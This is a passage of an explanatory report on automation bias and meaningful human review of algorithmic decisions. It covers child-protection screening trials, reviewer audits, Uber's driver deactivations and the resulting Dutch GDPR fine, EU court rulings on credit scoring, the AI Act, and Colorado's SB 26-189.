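De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped screeners catch the tool's errors. The screeners heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. They had time to read those records and knew how to interpret them because they had done the job before the tool existed. They also had the authority to disagree with the score, though they sometimes needed approval. The study looked back at past decisions and could not vary these conditions, so it cannot show which mattered most.

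Independent information was probably essential. In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals the same facts about applicants that the models could use. A reviewer with only those facts can object to how the model weighs them but cannot discover that one of them is wrong. The screeners may not have noticed the faulty scores either. If they formed a view from the call and the records, and treated the score as one more piece of evidence, a wrong score would do less damage even if nobody spotted it.

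Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change a person's category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

Experience may be the hardest of these conditions to preserve. Screeners who have always had a score may never learn to assess a family without one. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this possibility but could not test it with data from the tool's first 17 months.

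### A randomised trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a newer trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly selected set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20. The full sample was 4,681, and teams used the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it.

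Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. The teams did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

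The teams also investigated fewer black children with low scores, and harm did not detectably increase. Grimon and Mills advise caution about this result because black children made up only 4% of the sample. Estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but the changes were not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that experienced people can make better decisions with a tool than without one, but it does not measure how often they caught the tool's errors. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

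### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

An organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know how many errors they catch. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks all 1,000.

| | Model was right | Model was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agrees | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| Reviewer overrides | 20 | 40 | 60 |

An auditor who examined only the overrides would find that two-thirds of them were correct. That sounds good, but the reviewer missed 60 of the 100 errors and introduced 20 new ones:

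errors after review = model's errors − correct overrides + wrong overrides = 100 − 40 + 20 = 80

The rate of agreement is even less informative. This reviewer agreed with the model 94% of the time. Another reviewer with the same rate could have overridden 60 wrong decisions, leaving 40 errors, or 60 right ones, leaving 160. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about the officers' independence, but we cannot tell from the figure alone whether they should have disagreed more often.

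Auditors therefore need to examine a random sample of agreements too. If they re-examined 200 of the 940 in this example, they would expect to find about 13 errors. The EDPS recommends both audits and sampling, and warns that sampling after the event may find an error too late to prevent harm.

A manager could also plant cases with known errors. Software called Threat Image Projection already does this in airport-style X-ray screening. It inserts pictures of fictional weapons or other threats at unpredictable moments, then shows operators whether they caught them. A welfare office could put invented files in the queue, each with a wrong recommendation, and count how many of those recommendations the reviewers reject. The files would have to look realistic and include subtle errors as well as obvious ones. The EDPS presents the X-ray system as a way to keep reviewers alert, but cites no trial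 of planted errors in decisions about benefits, jobs or loans.

Both methods require a correct answer to compare with the reviewer's. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that hiring decisions may not have one, because the software's provider and the employer can interpret fairness differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove in law that automation bias affected a decision. Planting factual errors, such as a salary that contradicts the attached payslip, would avoid the dispute over fairness but test only part of the reviewer's job.

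### Which improvements researchers have tested

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output has some of the best experimental support. In the third apartment experiment, participants gave one price before they saw the model and another afterwards. Those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments. Comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than a direct test, but Green cites other studies that also found benefits, including one of the 2019 studies with Chen. The main drawback is that a reviewer who first decides every case unaided saves little time, so an agency might reserve the method for serious decisions and appeals.

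Researchers have tested explanations extensively, with mixed results. Some failed, as described above, but a 2023 study cited by the EDPS found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right. The EDPS paper recommends explainable systems but acknowledges that explanations sometimes increase overreliance.

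Training helps more when people see the system fail. The EDPS cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias, though Green notes that training does not eliminate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention evidence that people are less prone to the bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions.

A second reviewer can work independently or check the first one's decision. The EDPS observes that independent judgements prevent the first opinion from influencing the second, but it does not prefer either approach. Grimon and Mills found that their tool improved equity more in larger teams. They did not assign workers to teams at random, so other differences between the teams may explain this result.

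Some safeguards may make automation bias worse. Several agencies require reviewers to give a written reason or get a supervisor's approval when they override the model but not when they agree with it, which makes agreeing easier. Green lists such requirements among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. An agency could balance them by also asking reviewers to explain a random share of their agreements.

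### Making the agency justify the system first

Green doubts that better training and screen design can fully solve the problem and proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a report justifying the choice and then win approval from the public or an elected body.

The report would first address whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the answer would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely by itself, and too much human interference might make the results worse. An unreliable one should have no role in decisions that need a lot of judgement. In intermediate cases, people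 would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

If the agency planned to rely on reviewers, it would have to show that they could review the software's decisions effectively. It would test people and software together in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and continue monitoring after launch. Green suggests adapting existing approval procedures. Since 2018, for example, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they had responded.

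This would take months and cost money, and small agencies might give up on useful tools. Meanwhile, people would remain subject to the existing process, which may be worse. In the child protection trial, for example, a long delay could have meant more injured children.

Laboratory tests can also mislead. Lai and colleagues warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real-world use, and Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its internal tests but failed on live applications. No laboratory could have measured the fall in hospital admissions. An elected body could therefore approve a limited trial first and vote again once it has the results.

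Approval is a weak safeguard when the information behind it is wrong. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that wrongly said the way income was assessed would not change. Green's version is safer because the report would be public, so a welfare lawyer could have pointed out the mistake. But a majority may still approve a harsh system that affects only a minority, so people also need rights they can enforce in court.

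The EDPS takes up Green's idea of public evaluation and approval before deployment, but wants it to complement human review. It agrees that reviewers cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights.

### What individual review can still do

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article about fairness under the EU AI Act, identifies two others in the literature. A person can be held accountable for the decision, and can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Most of the experiments do not test either of these. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to be heard by a person who can restore it, even if such hearings do not raise average accuracy. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context require human judgement, but denies that adding a reviewer makes an unsuitable algorithm acceptable.

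An institution's approval of a model also cannot correct the model's mistakes in individual cases. If a thoroughly tested model decides 50,000 claims and gets 98% of them right, it still gets 1,000 wrong. Some of those claims will come from people whose circumstances are missing from the data. Ruth's insurer might not know that she lives alone up a flight of stairs, and a test of average accuracy would not reveal it.

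Ruth can tell a reviewer about the stairs, which gives the reviewer independent information like the Allegheny screeners had. An appeal with new evidence is therefore more likely to correct a mistake than a routine approval by someone who sees only the model's inputs and answer. But as in Medicare Advantage, appeals help only the people who file them, so Green is correct that a right to appeal is not sufficient protection.

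## Uber's driver deactivations and the European right to human review

Article 22 of the GDPR, a European law, gives some people the right to put such facts to a person who can change the decision. Uber's drivers have spent years testing this right. Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and Uber blocked their accounts, which ended their income from the app. Some drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European head office. Others complained to the French data protection regulator, which led to a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber is appealing the fine.

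### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR's own examples of covered decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

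An organisation may let software make such a decision alone only in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

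European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban, not as a right that people have to invoke, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody complains. This matters because few people invoke rights of this kind. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes survey research by the Dutch regulator, which found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could demand human intervention.

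The authorities' joint guidelines say that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch regulator added that reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people that they make automated decisions of this kind and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. They must do this when they collect someone's data (Article 13) and when that person later asks to see it (Article 15).

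### Two reviewers who never spoke to the driver

Suppose Karim drives for Uber in Lyon. Roadworks close a street, so he takes a longer route on three evenings, and the software flags the trips as deliberate detours to raise the fare. The location data is accurate, but it does not show why he left the shortest route.

In early 2021, the Amsterdam District Court reached different results in two cases about drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. In one, it treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates this order to 14 April, but a lecture on the Leiden University law blog Zwenneblog (2022) gives 24 February. Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself, so the judgment is weak evidence of how Uber's process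 worked.

Uber did defend the other case, which the court decided on 11 March. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber's risk team used software to detect possible fraud, and two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The court accepted that this was human involvement, so Article 22 did not apply. In a related judgment that month, the court ordered Uber's competitor Ola to explain the logic behind one of its automated decisions (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

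The value of requiring two people to agree depends on what they can see. Suppose each reviewer would approve 60% of mistaken flags. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 36% of them (0.6 × 0.6). If both read the same incomplete file, such as one that shows Karim's route but not the roadworks, they will tend to make the same errors, and the share could be close to 60%.

The drivers appealed, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. Uber had sent them a notice accusing them of breaking its terms by committing fraud, but nobody from the company had personal contact with them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber also told them its decision was final and they could not get their accounts back. The court held that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' involvement was more than "purely symbolic",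 so it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

The appeal court was right to expect Uber to prove that the review was real, because Uber knew who had reviewed each file, what they saw and how long they took, and the drivers did not. The ruling does not establish that the reviewers always followed the software. Even an organisation with good reviewers could lose such a case if it had kept no records of their work.

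Uber argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold information about its systems, but the court rejected this argument where the information was relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The case concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

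Even after these rulings, drivers may not know enough about a platform's data processing to ask for the right records. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (2023) mentions this obstacle. Karim, for example, could ask for his trip data without realising that he also needs the software's estimate of how long each trip should have taken.

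### The complaint from France

The fine came from a separate investigation. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says it received the complaint in 2020 and further material in 2021. A press release from the Swiss association PersonalData.IO, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), dates the complaint to 2019 and names Brahim Ben Ali as the drivers' leader. PersonalData.IO had helped the drivers obtain their data.

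Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office leads cross-border investigations. The case therefore went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), which worked with the CNIL. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection.

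The AP signed its new decision on 17 August 2026 and announced it on 21 August. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings, which cover 2018 to 2022 (some news reports say 2020 to 2022). Uber broke the ban in Article 22 by letting software block drivers, and broke Article 13 by not telling them enough about these decisions. The AP also found that Uber had since stopped both violations.

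These findings concern different decisions from those in the Amsterdam lawsuits, which were about permanent deactivation for fraud. In those cases, Uber could point to the involvement of two employees. The AP found no human involvement in the decisions it examined, so it did not have to judge whether a review was symbolic.

### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026) quotes Uber as saying that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". Uber also said it takes decisions affecting drivers' ability to earn extremely seriously and is fully committed to fair treatment, including human reviews, robust safeguards and a chance for drivers to appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

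Uber gave the Reuters journalist Sterling more specific answers in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The table compares these answers with the AP's findings.

| Type of block | AP's finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | automatic | usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | automatic | no specific answer |
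| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | automatic | it never automated permanent deactivations |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | no finding in the published summary | only after human review |

The two sides therefore directly contradict each other only about permanent deactivation for low ratings. Uber's explicit denial to Reuters is better evidence of its position than the journalist's paraphrase in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Gore-Langton writes that Uber "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did.

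In 2021 Uber told the broadcaster ITV that it deactivated no account without a human examining the algorithm's decision, UNLEASH (2021) reported. That may be true of permanent deactivations, but if Uber also meant temporary ones, its statement conflicts with the AP's finding that some of those happened without human review.

Neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared in August, so outsiders could not assess the evidence. Uber's records should settle much of the dispute. If an account closed seconds after a driver's average rating fell below a limit, and no employee had opened the file, the software made the decision. If an employee had opened it, a judge would have to ask what they looked at and whether they ever disagreed with the software.

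Uber also argued that the fine was too large because few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of a longer period and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126 to get about €6.5 million per driver is misleading. The AP has not published a total, so nobody outside the case can say whether the number of drivers was small.

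The GDPR caps such a fine at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion. The AP imposed 46% of the maximum, though the courts may reduce the fine. PPC Land reports that by May 2026 regulators had announced GDPR fines worth €7.1 billion, and that close to 40% of that sum was under challenge or already annulled. In October the European Data Protection Board noted that Uber's appeal was still pending.

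### What a driver gets from the fine

Uber would pay the fine to the Dutch state, not to drivers. If Karim usually earned €700 a week and Uber suspended him for ten days, he lost about €1,000 and still had to pay for his car. The fine would not compensate him, even if the courts uphold it. It also does not reopen any account or require Uber to review old cases.

A human review afterwards could have restored Karim's account but not the fares he missed. Review would have helped him most before the block. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at these decisions first. Some suspensions need to be immediate, for example when a passenger reports an assault. Inflated fares are less urgent, because Uber can refund the passenger and ask the driver for an explanation while he keeps working.

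Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a violation. Karim could estimate his loss from his earnings in earlier weeks, which Uber has on record. Causation would be harder to prove. The violation was the absence of a human decision, and Uber could argue that a reviewer would have suspended him anyway. Karim has a good answer, because evidence of the roadworks would probably have cleared him. A driver who really had inflated fares would have a much weaker claim, although Uber broke the same rule in both cases.

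PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the association was preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. Uber already faces another collective claim in the Amsterdam District Court, but that case concerns the algorithm that sets drivers' pay and allocates work, so a win there would not compensate drivers for wrongful suspensions. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations in the pay case.

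The fine may still protect other workers, since it gives companies a strong financial reason to check their systems. It cannot have caused Uber to end the practices, which stopped about four years earlier. The lawsuits and the French complaint may have contributed, but the published material does not show why Uber changed its process.

Human review would also fail to correct bias in passengers' ratings. If passengers tend to give drivers with foreign accents lower ratings, a reviewer who checks one driver's average will find that it was calculated correctly. To detect the bias, Uber or a regulator would have to compare ratings and deactivations across groups of drivers with similar records of complaints and cancelled trips. Article 22 does not itself require this comparison.

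### When a score counts as the decision

The EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has rejected another argument for avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

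In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court counted only the bank's decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores. SCHUFA would have owed the applicant nothing under Article 22.

Whether a credit score in effect determines the outcome of a loan application depends on how the bank uses it. If the bank refuses nearly everyone with a score below 40, whatever else is in the file, the score in effect determines the outcome. If loan officers often lend to such people after looking at their income and savings, it probably does not. The bank's records are therefore relevant to a claim against the credit agency.

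The ruling also suggests that if Uber's employees had the last word but almost always followed the fraud flag, a driver in Karim's position could argue that the flag was the decision. The SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a single company's internal process. The driver would also need evidence that the flag largely determined what the employees did, because a high rate of agreement alone would not prove it.

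### Explanations and trade secrets

The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court had to decide what counts as meaningful information about the logic of such a decision.

The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand how it used their data. The company does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not meet the requirement because most people could not use it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result.

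Uber could meet this standard in Karim's case by giving him the dates of the three trips the software flagged and telling him that each was at least 30% longer than the expected route. If two such trips would not have triggered a suspension, Uber could also tell him that. Karim could then point to the roadworks. An explanation of what would happen if one entry changed can still mislead when the outcome depends on a combination of entries, as it did in Ana's refusal notice.

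Even this much detail could sometimes reveal something a company has good reason to protect. If Uber published its exact limit, a dishonest driver could keep detours just below it. The court therefore ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must submit the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This may let companies withhold somewhat more from the person than the Amsterdam appeal court's rejection of Uber's argument might suggest, but they can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming secrecy. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. That November, according to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.

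Confidential inspection has a serious drawback because people cannot correct errors they are not allowed to see. A judge who reads Uber's detection rules in private may find them sensible without knowing Lyon's streets. The court can reduce the problem by releasing the facts of the person's own case and withholding only the general limits. It can also appoint an expert to test the software on invented trips. The court must make sure it has the version of the software that made the decision, which Uber could prove with a cryptographic commitment like the one proposed for the visa lottery.

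### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that employers use to recruit people, monitor their performance or end their contracts, and the list covers self-employed workers in some situations. Software that recommends deactivating drivers could be included if it meets the Act's definition of AI, though a simple rule based on a fixed minimum rating might not meet that definition.

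Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect awareness alone to be enough.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer whose decision significantly harms them and is based on a listed high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when software did not make the decision alone. If Uber's two employees had reviewed Karim's file carefully and still deactivated him, he could ask how the software had influenced them, but Article 86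 would not entitle him to a new decision.

Amendments in 2026 postponed the requirements for listed high-risk systems, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter that generally applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for classifying those systems start later. A driver therefore probably could not rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

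Drivers may get more help from the EU's 2024 directive on platform work. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive removes the argument over whether a short suspension is significant enough for Article 22. Courts will still have to decide how much thought the human must give each decision.

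### Proposals to weaken the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would set out when organisations may make fully automated decisions. It would also state that they may do so under a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Writing in October 2026, Rijo still treated the original article as the law in force.

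The proposal would probably have helped Uber, which could have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary to perform its contracts with drivers. Drivers would still have had the right to demand human intervention afterwards, but Karim would have lost income before he could contest his suspension.

The United Kingdom already made a similar change on 5 February 2026, when its law began to allow significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data. If Uber blocked a British driver today, the driver could therefore not rely on the ban that helped British drivers in 2023.

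European data protection regulators plan action on recruitment in 2027. Job applicants are in a weaker position than Uber's drivers, who at least knew they had lost their accounts. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked the applications, and so has no reason to ask for human review. Regulators could ask employers how often recruiters interviewed applicants the software had ranked low. They could also have experienced recruiters reassess a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the rankings.

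## Colorado's change from duties on design to review on request

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a law on how organisations manage the risks of decision software with one that mainly sets out what they must do for people after an unfavourable decision. The first law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 but never took effect. The second, SB 26-189, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Like the GDPR, it gives people a way to request human review, and it also covers decisions in which software only assisted.

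### The law that never took effect

SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Its central requirement was reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by "high-risk" systems.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | required | dropped |
| Risk management programme | required | dropped |
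| Impact assessment | required | dropped |
| Notice to people affected | detailed | simpler |
| Correction of wrong data | yes | yes |
| Reconsideration | appeal | human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

Critics considered the first law too complex and too burdensome for businesses, and thought it might slow innovation (DCI Consulting, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). Lawmakers failed to amend it in 2025 and postponed its start from February to June 2026, while Governor Jared Polis set up a working group to draft a replacement. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the first law in court (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Senators introduced the new bill on 1 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*,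 2026).

The complaint about burden had some merit, because a duty of reasonable care does not specify how much testing a small business must do. But the old law offered a defence to organisations that found and fixed their own violations and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Lawmakers could have kept a narrower duty, such as a yearly comparison of results across groups. Because the law never took effect, nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

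### Which decisions the act covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. A refusal counts as an adverse outcome, and a much worse price can also count.

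The software must also "materially influence" the decision, meaning that its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A landlord's software might only decide the order in which staff read applications. If the apartment goes to the first acceptable applicant, that order can determine who gets it, so the software probably meets the test. A program that merely puts an applicant's documents into one folder does not meet it.

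The act left the detailed rules to the attorney general, whose office published a draft on 11 August 2026, issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The office adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter about recruitment.

One dispute was about how to tell whether software had influenced a decision that a person formally made. The interim draft presumed influence if the software's output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision agreed with it. The deployer could rebut this presumption, for example with evidence that staff had independently reviewed substantial information.

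Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A careful reviewer would trigger it by reaching the same answer as an accurate tool. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado ADMT Comments* (2026) had asked the state to exclude tools whose users exercise independent judgement, even if they often agree with the software.

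The Chamber is right that agreement alone proves little. But the deployer should bear the burden of proof, as in the Uber appeal, because only the deployer can show how its staff handled the file. A landlord could gather good evidence by having staff write down their own view of each application before they see the score. This also seems to help reviewers correct a model's mistakes.

The final rules keep a presumption. According to the passage Staney quotes, it applies when the software produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that the deployer reviews before or during the decision.

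Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because these tools exercise no discretion. This would be a serious mistake, since Robodebt's formula caused harm without exercising any discretion. A fixed cut-off on a learned score is no safer, because the model that calculates the score determines who passes.

The act itself contains large exemptions:

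- Activities related to fraud prevention technology do not count as consequential decisions.
- Most of the act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include hospitals and health insurers, except when they make employment decisions.
- Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms are treated as compliant in their insurance business.
- Work counts only if it creates or may create a relationship between an employer and an employee.

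Ruth therefore could not use the act against her Medicare Advantage insurer. Federal law also overrides most state rules for such plans. In Colorado, a driver like Karim, whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, could face two obstacles: the fraud exemption and the limit to employees.

### What a refused person can demand

A deployer must notify people before using covered software, but a prominent public notice or a link near the point of application is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must send the person a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it, instructions for getting more information, and an explanation of their rights. The further information includes the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

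This list does not include the reasons for the decision. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added the principal reasons and, if the outcome depended on a score, the score. Under the draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the software influenced an adverse outcome.

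That provision would prohibit using a model for these decisions if nobody could explain its results even in outline. It would give organisations a strong reason to choose the readable models that Rudin recommends. It could also encourage them to buy software that generates plausible reasons but, as in Ana's notice, leaves out the decisive one. A regulator would therefore have to test the stated reasons by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changed.

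People may also ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for "meaningful human review" of the decision. The reviewer needs authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and the act adds four conditions. The reviewer must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the software's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

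The developer may keep its source code, model weights and other trade secrets from the reviewer. This is a sensible compromise for most challenges. A reviewer deciding whether an eviction record belongs to the right person, for example, needs the court file, not the model's weights. Secrecy matters more when the data are correct but the applicant claims that the model gives one factor far too much importance. A reviewer could investigate that claim by running altered applications through the software, without access to the weights, but the act does not require developers to make such tests possible.

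Automation bias makes the ban on defaulting to the output harder to enforce. The August draft would have helped by requiring a record of when the review took place, what evidence the reviewer had and why they approved or changed the decision. It would also have required an independent reviewer where feasible, protected reviewers from retaliation and barred automated tools from assisting in the review.

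Crenshaw argued that the interim draft's requirements for reviewers were too prescriptive, saying that the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. This summary omits three of the act's four conditions.

### A rejected tenant

Suppose Leila applies for an apartment in Denver. The management company's software gives her a score of 52 out of 100, and staff refuse anyone below 60. A data broker's file lists an eviction case against her but omits that a court dismissed it two years ago. Without that entry, her score would have been 68.

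The company can first deny that the act applies. If the software had instead flagged her payslip as a possible forgery, the company could invoke the exemption for fraud prevention. The exemption mentions controls "required under state or federal law", but it is unclear whether those words limit the whole exemption or only the last items in its list. If they limit only the last items, an honest applicant with an unusual payslip would have no right under the act to a notice or a review.

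If the act does apply, time becomes the main problem. The act sets no deadline for the review, but the August draft allowed 45 days for a data request and another 45 for a review. If the company uses all the time allowed, Leila's case could run like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company refuses Leila |
| 4 | It lets the apartment to someone else |
| 30 | It sends the notice |
| 31 | She asks for her data |
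| 76 | The data arrive, and she sees the eviction entry |
| 77 | She asks for a review and sends the court's dismissal |
| 122 | The reviewer answers |

The August draft required the company to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but the new tenant moved in long before Leila could ask for a review. The company could offer her its next similar apartment, but the act does not specify what it owes her once the original has been rented. The simplest improvement would be to send the notice with the refusal. Software that scores an application in seconds can produce a letter the same day, and a landlord could hold the apartment for 48 hours at little cost.

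The notice may also give Leila too little information. Under the August draft, "credit score and length of employment" was a specific enough reason, so "rental history and credit score" would probably qualify too. She would not learn from this that the problem was a dismissed court case. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the interim draft in which Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised this weakness. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says it counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record, the requirement and how the employer applied it.

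Leila also needs to know where the eviction entry came from. The interim draft required deployers to name their data sources, including brokers and courts. Crenshaw called this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and wanted them to disclose only categories of source. The Chamber argued that the word "categories" in the act's phrase "types, categories, and sources of personal data" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This argument is weak because "categories" can naturally refer to the data, with "sources" as a separate item. If Leila learns only that the company used "public records", she may persuade this landlord to ignore the entry, but the next landlord will still buy a file that contains it.

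The Chamber made a better point about tracing data further back, since a landlord can easily name the broker it paid but may not know which of several databases the broker searched. The landlord could name the broker and leave the broker to account for the databases.

The interim draft also gave Leila access to her score. Crenshaw objected that people could use scores to work out how a company's model works. A single score reveals very little about a model, though someone who collected thousands might learn more. Leila can see from a score of 52 against a limit of 60 that one wrong entry could have decided the outcome.

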